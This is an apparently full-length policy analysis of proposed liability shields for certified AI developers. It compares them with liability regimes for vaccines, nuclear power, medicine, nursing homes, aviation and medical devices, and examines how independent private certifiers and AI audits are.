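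Courts have rarely tested the SAFETY Act's protection. None had applied it by December 2015, according to Inside Government Contractors' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the festival grounds and the hotel from which the gunman fired, had hired a security company with a SAFETY Act certification. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that the act protected it as the security company's customer. It agreed to settle for up to $800 million, paid mostly by its insurers, before any court had decided the question. A deployer of a certified AI model might make a similar argument under a bill that didn't specify who could use the defense.

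#### Cybersecurity in Ohio

Ohio's 2018 law gives businesses an affirmative defense against tort suits that blame a data breach on inadequate security. To use the defense, a business must have had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. The program can vary with the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework's publisher revises it, businesses that rely on it have a year to conform to the new version.

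Nobody has to certify the program in advance. A company that wants the defense must prove in court that it followed the framework, and the plaintiff can try to show that it ignored its own written plan. A judge or jury therefore examines what the company did. The defense is less valuable than the protection in SB 813's original version, because the company may have to go through much of a trial to establish it.

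Under such a law, the home-repair company would have to prove that its testing reasonably conformed to the framework. Forgetting one test might not defeat that claim, but it would be evidence against it.

Other states have copied Ohio's idea with changes. Utah withholds its defense from a business that knew of a specific threat and didn't act on it in a reasonable time. Connecticut blocks only punitive damages, so victims of a breach can still recover their losses. Both versions still give companies some reward for following a framework, but reduce the risk that a company will neglect security once it qualifies.

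#### Vaccines

By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the vaccine's three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to keep vaccines available and compensate injured children.

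A family must first bring its claim to a federal program, where it doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The program pays medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers, often even when the family loses. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

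A family can reject the result and sue, but the act limits what it can win. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently. Families can still sue over a contaminated batch. Courts presume that warnings were adequate if the manufacturer followed FDA requirements. A family can overcome this presumption by proving that the company deceived the agency or, with clear and convincing evidence, that the company failed to take due care despite complying.

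HB 628 uses the same standard of proof, but proof of ordinary carelessness doesn't overcome its presumption, and no fund compensates people who lose their claims.

#### Nuclear power

Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. The Price-Anderson Act caps the total that victims can recover, and in return requires the industry to arrange the money in advance. The operator of each large reactor must carry $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the act for another 40 years.

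Complying with safety rules doesn't excuse a nuclear plant operator from paying. After the most serious kind of accident, the operator can't defend itself by arguing that it was careful, so victims mainly have to prove that the accident caused their losses. The law trades some compensation in the worst cases for quicker and more certain payment in the rest. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

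This resembles what economic theory might suggest for AI catastrophes, because it caps liability at an amount that no single company could pay anyway. But victims of a $100 billion disaster would recover less than a fifth of their losses unless Congress voted for more. Pooling liability would also be harder among AI developers than among reactor operators, because there are few large developers, and a small company could build a dangerous model while contributing little to the pool.

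### AI laws that reward following a framework

Texas and Colorado have passed AI laws with compliance defenses, but these defenses apply to penalties sought by the state attorney general and don't affect lawsuits by injured people. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on January 1, 2026. Its prohibitions include developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide, crime or unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties for violations that can't be fixed range from $80,000 to $200,000 each.

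In these suits, Texas courts presume that the company used reasonable care. A company is also not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. The last part of this clause, on NIST's generative AI guidance, is badly drafted. DLA Piper (2025) reads it as a separate safe harbor for companies that substantially comply with the guidance or another recognized framework. But the sentence is about how a company discovers a violation, and it ends with "an internal review process", so it could mean that a company is protected when it finds a violation through an internal review and also follows a framework. On that reading, a company that followed the framework but discovered nothing would have no defense.

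Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was clearer and stricter. To use its defense, a company had to find the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and then cure it. The company also had to comply with both NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework at least as strict as the law. The defense applied only to actions brought by the attorney general.

The legislature delayed the law and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one about automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has no framework defense. It preserves existing rights under product liability law, and complying with it doesn't excuse a company from any other law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of the defense matters less than it seems, because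 the new duties are simple enough that companies need it less. Companies mainly have to give people notice, keep records and offer human review of some decisions. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new Colorado law does give developers one protection in discrimination suits, where they are liable only for uses that they intended, advertised or agreed to. This loosely resembles Ball's protection from misuse claims, but developers get it without hiring an auditor or following a framework.

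### What the AI proposals copy and what they leave out

SAFETY Act certification is the closest model for the AI proposals. In both, a company volunteers for a review and receives strong protection for a limited time. HB 628 is more generous to victims in one way, because its presumption can be defeated not only by lies in the application but also by recklessness and broken promises. The presumption covers only the risks that the private regulator checked, which follows the same logic as the Texas rule about product standards. The exception for broken promises resembles *Riegel*, which lets claims survive when a company doesn't build a device as approved.

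The most important difference between these laws and the AI proposals is who examines the product. DHS reviews anti-terrorism technology itself, the FDA reviews drugs and vaccines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews reactors. In the AI proposals, officials would review only the private regulators. Ohio's cybersecurity law doesn't involve an official review either, but a court decides afterwards whether the business followed the framework. Under SB 813's original text, a developer's certificate could have defeated a claim without any official or court examining how careful the developer had been.

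Vaccine makers and reactor operators also pay into systems that compensate victims, and sellers of anti-terrorism products must carry insurance. Neither Ball's plan nor the liability clauses in the state bills would make protection depend on insurance or a contribution to a fund. Legislators could add either requirement without changing how certification works. Developers would then have to pay for more than the audit to get immunity.

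Congress also had better evidence that vaccine makers and the nuclear industry needed protection than it has for AI developers. Vaccine makers were leaving the market, and insurers would not fully cover nuclear plants, but AI developers keep releasing models while facing dozens of lawsuits. Supporters of the exchange mostly want protection for a different reason, which is to persuade developers to accept oversight. Congress didn't need to persuade vaccine makers or nuclear plant operators, because they already had to have licenses.

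Most of these bargains cover a narrow class of events, such as a terrorist attack or a data breach. SB 813's original defense would have covered nearly any personal injury or property damage involving a certified model. Michigan's drug immunity is the best precedent for protection that broad with no fund or insurance for the people whose claims it blocks. But that immunity depended on years of clinical trials and a full FDA review, and Michigan's legislators still decided to end it.

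## What happened to safety where liability was weakened

States and Congress have limited lawsuits many times, and researchers have checked whether injuries rose afterwards. Most of these studies concern American medicine, and their results conflict. Many find no change in patients' health, while one of the most detailed finds more medical mistakes. Fewer studies cover companies, but several suggest that the threat of lawsuits affects how much companies do for safety. Most of these laws weakened liability without requiring anything in return, so the studies are better evidence about the risks of a liability shield than about the benefits of certification.

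### Caps on damages in medicine

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped malpractice damages for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that such caps were associated with higher rates of preventable injuries in hospitals. An earlier version compared the five states with 26 that adopted no cap in that period and put the increase at 10% to 15%, according to a 2015 review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell.

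The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise. Zabinski and Black concluded that hospitals made more mistakes after the caps, but that the additional mistakes were usually not serious enough to kill patients. They counted injuries using hospital billing records, which miss many of them, and acknowledged that some other change in the five states might explain the result.

Engstrom found it surprising that caps had any effect, because malpractice law so rarely punishes careless doctors. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six good claims brings no payment, so a negligently injured patient has about a 1 in 60 chance of getting any money. That money usually comes from the doctor's insurer, which seldom raises that doctor's premium. A lawsuit would probably affect a large AI developer more directly, since the developer might have to pay much of a big award itself.

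Most earlier studies found no effect of liability on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, some covering more than one outcome, of whether care is better where doctors and hospitals face more liability.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no link to liability | Found some link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
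| Deaths outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill 2020), an editorial published with the review, accepted its main conclusion but gave reasons why the review might understate deterrence. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measures of liability included malpractice claims, their cost or the price of insurance. But bad care also causes claims, so a hospital that is sued often may look worse than its neighbors even if the lawsuits are making it more careful. Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017) found a strong link between hospitals' injury rates and their malpractice claims in Florida and Texas, which supports this concern. Their finding also counts against the complaint that malpractice suits have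 little to do with the quality of care.

Doctors often don't know their state's law or when it changes, as Sage and Underhill also pointed out. They also have reasons to be careful besides liability, because they care about their patients and their reputations. An AI developer has lawyers who follow legislation, and its engineers rarely meet the people injured when someone misuses a model. These differences suggest that liability could affect developers more than it affects doctors.

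Studies of infrequent events may need to pool many patients to detect an effect, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022). For AI catastrophes, no sample will ever be large enough, so a study that found no change after a liability shield would provide almost no evidence about them.

A more recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), is more favorable to caps. It draws on more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on noneconomic damages reduce health spending and attract doctors in some circumstances, without generally making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the research. The review lists Zabinski and Black's result as an exception, along with a 2012 study by Cotet that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Two other studies found fewer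 deaths from accidents other than road accidents, perhaps because more doctors were available.

Studies of caps on malpractice damages disagree, partly because they measure different things. Overall death rates in hospitals seem to change little. Non-fatal mistakes may become more common, but the best evidence for that comes from five states that all changed their laws within about two years.

#### Making each defendant pay its own share

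A different reform, which many states have adopted, limits joint and several liability, and it seems to have improved care. Joint and several liability lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, even one that contributed little to the injury. Among the results on childbirth that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected, six showed improvement after such limits, three showed no effect, and none showed harm. A plausible explanation is that a careless doctor could no longer leave a richer hospital to pay the whole award.

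Ball worries that plaintiffs would pursue Anthropic over a product that another company built on its model. Limiting joint and several liability would address part of that worry without certification. Anthropic would pay only for its own share of the fault, and the company that built the product would have more reason to be careful. But victims would recover less whenever the company most at fault had no money.

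### Patients who could not sue at all

Caps reduce what patients can win, but SB 813's original defense would have blocked nearly every injury claim. The closest medical comparison is US military hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied them when active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment there. Their family members could sue, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

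Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so Frakes and Gruber used the closure of base hospitals to isolate its effect. When a base hospital closed, service members moved from doctors they could not sue to doctors they could. Their relatives changed hospitals too, but could sue both before and after. If the service members' care changed more than their relatives' did, liability is a likely reason. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they called the evidence "suggestive". Their later study of births also found no effect on the health of mothers and babies, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio.

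This is good evidence that some medical tests do more to protect doctors from lawsuits than patients from disease. Some precautions that AI developers take may be similar, such as paperwork meant mainly to impress a jury.

But the result on safety is hard to apply to AI. A relative who sued over care at a base hospital had to sue the federal government rather than the doctor, so doctors there did not risk their own money when treating either group. A salaried military doctor also gains very little by skipping a test, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test saves money and may release its model before a competitor does.

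### What the law asks of doctors

Some states used to judge doctors by local customs and later switched to national standards of care. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) used hospital discharge records to study how care changed after the switch. Scores on their quality measures rose, according to NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014). The gains came in places where care had been poor, and Frakes and Jena detected no change where it was already good.

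"Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?" found no evidence that care got worse when the law began to accept lower-quality care, or after states capped damages. This conflicts with Zabinski and Black's finding that safety declined after caps. One possible explanation is that doctors who have learned a better way of treating patients keep using it even when the law no longer requires it. Such habits would protect safety less in AI development, because a new model can bring dangers that they don't address.

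The study supports one part of the case for private regulators, that a demanding standard can improve the worst performers. It is also relevant to Weil's fear that courts will ask only for the industry's usual precautions, as they did in medicine when they judged doctors by local custom. But patients could still sue for ordinary negligence when a doctor fell below the national standard. Liability therefore enforced the standard that led to the improvement, and Ohio's HB 628 would remove much of that enforcement.

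#### A safe harbor for following guidelines

Doctors have long asked for protection from malpractice suits when they follow published medical guidelines, and certification would offer AI developers similar protection. In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined closed malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 to see how such a rule would have changed them.

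A safe harbor for doctors who followed guidelines would have changed the outcome of very few malpractice claims. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports a shift in the doctor's favor in 1% of claims, while Healthcare Dive gives 3 claims out of 970, or about 0.3%. Guidelines seldom covered the care that patients were suing over. Kachalia and colleagues saw more promise in the effect on safety, because a safe harbor might encourage doctors to follow guidelines and so avoid some injuries.

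The two findings are in some tension, because a doctor has little reason to change how they practice for a protection that would matter in one claim out of a hundred. The safe harbor was hypothetical, so the Oregon study could not observe whether doctors would change.

AI certificates could have the same problem if they cover only the risks that a private regulator checked, as in Ohio and Minnesota. A certificate for cyberattacks and biological weapons would not protect OpenAI in the pending suits over suicide. A certificate covering every kind of injury would protect developers more, but it would also block claims about dangers that nobody had examined.

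### Nursing homes during the pandemic

Nursing homes resemble AI developers more than doctors do, because a home's managers decide how much to spend on safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, about 43 states gave nursing homes some immunity from lawsuits. Jill Horwitz, David Zingmond and colleagues followed staffing from January 2018 to March 2023 at 13,205 homes, about 86% of which received immunity. Staffing at the homes with immunity fell by 2.5% compared with homes in the other states, according to UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities from COVID-19 malpractice* (2026).

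Staffing at the average nursing home in states that granted immunity fell by almost eight hours a day, or 5.2 minutes per resident. CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity* reports that the cuts fell mainly on nursing assistants, who provide much of the direct care, while registered nurses' hours stayed about the same. The researchers think that immune homes may have tried less hard to find staff when workers were scarce and expensive.

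Only about 1,800 homes were in states without immunity, and the pandemic affected some states more than others, so something other than immunity could explain part of the gap. The researchers also had no data on residents' health. But *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (2026) found that an Illinois payment reform that rewarded higher staffing was associated with modest improvements in some aspects of residents' health, so the cuts probably did some harm.

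The nursing homes did not have to pass an inspection or meet a new standard to get immunity, while a certified AI developer would at least have to keep doing whatever its private regulator required. Even so, a developer that is safe from lawsuits could keep the tests its certificate requires and cut the rest. At the homes, assistants' hours fell and nurses' hours didn't, perhaps partly because federal rules require a registered nurse on duty for at least eight hours a day but don't set a number of assistants.

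One state's law would affect a developer less than it affects a nursing home, which does all its business in one place. About 3.5% of Americans live in Ohio, so if only people injured there lost their claims, a developer that sells the same model nationwide would still have nearly as much reason to make it safe, though the people injured in Ohio would lose compensation.

### Small aircraft and cars

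The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to study how losing the right to sue affects the people who own and fly the planes. They found that accidents became less likely, by an estimated 13.6% or so according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

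Safety improved because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect money from the manufacturer after a crash. A change in liability usually affects both the maker and the user of a product, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Here the makers had built the planes many years earlier and no longer controlled them, so they could hardly have caused the improvement.

For the same reason, the study reveals little about how a shield would affect AI developers, who can update a hosted model at any time. It does suggest that shielding developers could make some users more careful. The homeowner, for example, might check the app's advice before touching the ceiling light. But a hacker who uses a model to attack a warehouse is already liable, and the warehouse owner cannot make the developer or the hacker more careful.

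According to AVweb's *GARA*, the act still lets people sue the manufacturer if they were not aboard the plane, were medical transport passengers, or can show that the manufacturer knowingly deceived the Federal Aviation Administration. The act also shifted lawsuits toward pilots, owners, mechanics and makers of component parts. It therefore resembles Weil's suggestion to block only users' claims, and an AI law modeled on the act would leave the deployer liable. SB 813's original text would have protected the deployer and blocked third parties' claims, so the good results from aviation are not evidence for that bill.

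No-fault car insurance laws are a better test of what happens when strangers lose their claims. Under these laws, people injured in a crash collect from an insurer and give up some or all of their right to sue the other driver. Some researchers found that road deaths rose markedly after New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems. Others, using data from US states, found no effect, and Engstrom judged in Jotwell that about a dozen attempts had not settled the question. Even if no-fault laws are harmless, weaker liability for AI developers might not be, because drivers can die from their own carelessness, a danger AI developers don't face.

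### Medical devices

The 2008 *Riegel* decision protected makers of medical devices from most state lawsuits if the devices had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Of the changes researchers have studied, this one most resembles the exchange, because a company had to pass a thorough review to get the protection.

Lawsuits over those devices declined after the decision, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2024). Lawsuits discourage both the companies that are sued and others that make the same kind of device from introducing new ones. The research indicates that *Riegel* prevented this effect for devices with the protected approval. But the researchers also found that lawsuits appear to lead companies to develop safer devices, based on the number and severity of reported injuries and malfunctions and on the text of patents. Protection may therefore bring more new products but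 weaken the pressure to make them safe. Approved devices did not necessarily become more dangerous after 2008, since the FDA continued to review them.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied nearly the reverse of the exchange. The FDA had moved some established types of medical device into categories with lighter review, which also exposed some makers to more lawsuits. Rogers compared these types with others that the FDA had not moved. More companies entered the market, and prices of medical procedures fell. Serious injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where liability was higher. Rogers concluded that liability and technical standards can partly replace review before sale.

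If AI were similar, legislators could relax oversight and rely more on lawsuits, which is the opposite of what Ball and Fathom proposed. But the FDA chose types of device that doctors had used for years, and a faulty device usually injures one patient at a time. The most advanced AI models are new, and one failure could injure many people at once. Rogers's result seems more relevant to products like the home-repair app than to a model that could help someone make a virus.

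### Whether product liability is worth its cost

In 2010 two pairs of law professors disagreed in the Harvard Law Review about how much product liability achieves. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argued that it is often not worth having for widely sold products. Companies whose products hurt people lose customers, and many products must meet safety regulations anyway, so lawsuits may add little safety. The paper cited studies of several widely sold products in support. It also argued that lawsuits are expensive, since getting one dollar to a victim through the courts takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

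Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence did not come close to showing this. In their reading, the article treated lawsuits as adding nothing to the incentives that regulators and markets already provide, and almost nothing to the compensation that victims get from insurance. They also argued that it left out other benefits of liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, restated their claim that for many products the benefits of liability were likely to be smaller than the costs, which can be true even if lawsuits make those products somewhat safer.

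Later research partly supports both sides. The study of military hospitals fits Polinsky and Shavell's doubts, at least for medicine, where professional norms are strong. The studies of nursing homes and medical devices suggest that liability can still matter in heavily regulated industries, which favors Goldberg and Zipursky. None of these studies totals all the costs and benefits, so it remains unclear whether the extra safety is worth the legal expense.

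Polinsky and Shavell thought product liability might still be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak, and both are weak for much of the harm that AI could do. Customers might abandon an app that gives dangerous advice about wiring, if they hear about the accidents. They have much less reason to stop using a code-writing model because an intruder used it against somebody else's warehouse, and few US laws yet require anyone to check such a model before release. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning therefore supports keeping liability for the claims that Ball's safe harbor would block.

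Lawsuits may add less to safety once a private regulator as thorough as the FDA certifies developers, because certification would then be strong regulation in itself. But SB 813's original text would have protected a developer as soon as it had a certificate, before anyone knew whether the private regulator was any good.

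## Whether a private certificate is good evidence of due care

A presumption of due care makes sense only if the certified developers who end up in court have usually been careful. That may not be true even if most certificates are accurate, because careless developers cause more than their share of accidents. Suppose private regulators certify 1,000 developers, of which 900 are careful and 100 are careless. In a year, 1% of the careful developers and 10% of the careless ones seriously injure someone. If each injury leads to a lawsuit, 9 careful developers and 10 careless ones are sued. Although 90% of the certificates were correct, a court that presumed due care in all 19 lawsuits would be wrong in more than half of them.

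Nobody has measured how accurate AI certificates are. Their accuracy will depend on what private regulators can check and on whether they gain or lose by reporting what they find.

### What outside evaluators can establish

In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory cleared a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavor, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, which nobody had tested for, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes this case and argues that AI poses a similar difficulty. Regulators would need a complete list of safety requirements and an experiment that reliably shows whether a model meets each one. They don't yet have either.

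Outside evaluators can still learn useful things, for example by sending a chatbot thousands of dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most of them work only with public information and products that anyone can use. They rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Developers sometimes grant deeper access, usually under private contracts, but can then influence what the evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

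Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels. The best current audits reach only the lowest, at which evaluators rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more non-public information and an examination of the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an evaluator rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about liability, all co-wrote the paper, though co-authors did not have to endorse every claim.

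A certificate based on a current audit is therefore decent evidence that a model passed certain tests, but weaker evidence about how its developer makes decisions. Negligence suits are usually about those decisions. The home-repair company's certificate could not show that a manager would forget to schedule a test several months later.

Certificates also go out of date. A developer may retrain the model or connect it to new tools, so an app that once only gave advice about wiring can now switch a customer's circuits on and off. Customers may also start using the app for something the evaluator never considered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that every audit list its assumptions and lapse automatically once an important one no longer holds. They also propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring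 and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

Ohio's HB 628 and Minnesota's SF 4636 deal with part of this. Both bills would have private regulators demand disclosure of risks from later modifications, and would require them to withdraw certification from a developer that stops cooperating with monitoring. But the certificate and the presumption stay in force until the private regulator withdraws certification. If certificates instead expired automatically when a model changed, a developer that wanted to keep its protection would have to show that the change was safe. This would be expensive for companies that update their models almost weekly.

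### Who chooses and pays the private regulator

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified auditor every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, though the other rules look strict. Auditors need technical qualifications, must renew their certification every two years, and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state can decertify any who file inaccurate reports.

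*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

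Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly would have cost some of them about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

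The reform made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors. Plants in the reformed group then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the state saves its harshest penalties for them.

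The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor that wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

The AI laws and bills keep the feature that the experiment removed, which is that the company under examination picks its examiner.

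| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reform | SB 813 as signed | HB 628 and SF 4636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | Not specified |
| Repeat checks | Very few | 20% of readings, at random | None required | Possible, but no set number |

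SB 813's final text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, bars a private regulator from accepting terms that make its payment depend on what it finds, and requires it to reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. These rules stop a developer from paying only for a good result, but not from hiring a more lenient private regulator the following year. That risk is modest in California, where an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit.

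A private regulator's independence matters more in Ohio, where a certificate could decide the case. HB 628 requires private regulators to be independent of the AI industry but leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the attorney general, according to Maisva. Those rules must cover private regulators' funding and board composition. The attorney general could use them to require something like Gujarat's central fund, though the bill itself does not. Under SF 4636, applicants propose their own independence policies and the state judges them.

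Both bills rely mainly on the threat that a private regulator will lose its license. The state must revoke the license on much the same grounds as in SB 813's 2025 text, including lost independence, obsolete methods and harm caused by a certified product. It may let the private regulator fix the problem first. SB 813 as signed requires the state to consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and several other failings when it writes its revocation procedures. That list does not include harm caused by an audited system.

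Revoking licenses over obsolete methods makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but an official would have to notice that the methods no longer work. The rule about harm takes effect only after someone has been hurt. It gives private regulators a reason to test carefully, but also a reason to blame an injury on something other than the product they certified. Revoking a regulator's license might not help the person already injured, since both presumptions depend on whether the product was certified on the day of the injury.

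Gujarat could also strike off auditors, but false reporting was still common. The random repeat checks are probably the easiest part of the reform to copy. A state could have a second evaluator rerun some of a private regulator's tests on the same version of a model, which would expose invented results. It would be much harder to recheck a judgment that a developer had taken "heightened care", because two honest evaluators might disagree. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. A nonprofit that tests AI models because it worries about them may be harder to corrupt than an auditor who sells cheap pollution reports.

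### Who pays when the private regulator is wrong

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010, filled with industrial silicone instead of medical gel to save money. European law required an outside certifier to approve PIP's quality controls before PIP could sell implants, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a violation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* reports that PIP knew in advance about the visits between 1998 and 2008, and that TÜV never examined the implants themselves.

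French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt. By one estimate the fraud had 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. Many of them sued TÜV, and courts in different countries disagreed about whether it had to pay.

In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000 and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine implants, but had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules. It left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court then found that Schmitt had not shown TÜV should have known about the fraud before she received her implants. In a later PIP case, the same court accepted that a certifier can be liable to patients with whom it has no contract, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal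 Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).

A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million to about 1,700 victims. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it two years later (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015)). France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In February 2021 the Aix-en-Provence court, ruling on a separate group of claims, ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

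The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023 (*Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*). PIP had falsified invoices to hide the industrial silicone, but its recorded purchases of approved gel were too small for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it had bought none. TÜV's auditors had access to those accounts. The court also faulted the auditors for playing down the problems they did find, recommending that PIP keep its certification, and growing closer to the company over the years. It sent some of the claims to another appeals court, 13 years after the fraud came to light.

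TÜV's lawyer complained that PIP, the manufacturer responsible for the deception, was missing from the case. PIP had also deceived TÜV, and a French court had convicted PIP's founder of that fraud. The women sued TÜV, the certifier, because PIP had no money. An AI developer might have money, but a liability shield could prevent its victims from suing it, and the private regulator might be the only remaining defendant.

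The private regulator might have protection too. HB 628's presumption applies to suits over injuries caused by a certified AI product and is not limited to suits against developers, so a private regulator accused of careless certification could try to use it. Most of the failings that defeat the presumption concern what a defendant told or promised the private regulator, so the victim might have to prove that the regulator was reckless. SF 4636 is worded as broadly. The FRONTIER Act would expressly shield private regulators unless they committed willful misconduct.

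#### Would liability improve certification or end it?

Suppose a private regulator charges $500,000 to examine the code-writing model, which could cause $100 million of harm. A more thorough examination would cost another $300,000 and reduce the chance of harm from 5% to 4%, preventing $1 million of expected harm. A private regulator liable for its own carelessness would do the extra work and raise its price. One with no liability could skip the work unless its license or reputation was at risk.

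Now suppose courts made the private regulator pay for every accident at a company it had certified. Even after the thorough examination, its expected liability would be $4 million, several times its fee, so it would have to charge far more or close. Liability only for carelessness is therefore much more likely to improve certification without ending it. French courts held TÜV liable on roughly that basis, faulting it for ignoring warning signs and not simply for certifying a bad product.

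A small private regulator couldn't pay $100 million, so compulsory insurance would probably be necessary. When PIP was selling implants, European law already required certifiers of medical devices to carry liability insurance. An insurer would also have a reason to ask how carefully the private regulator worked.

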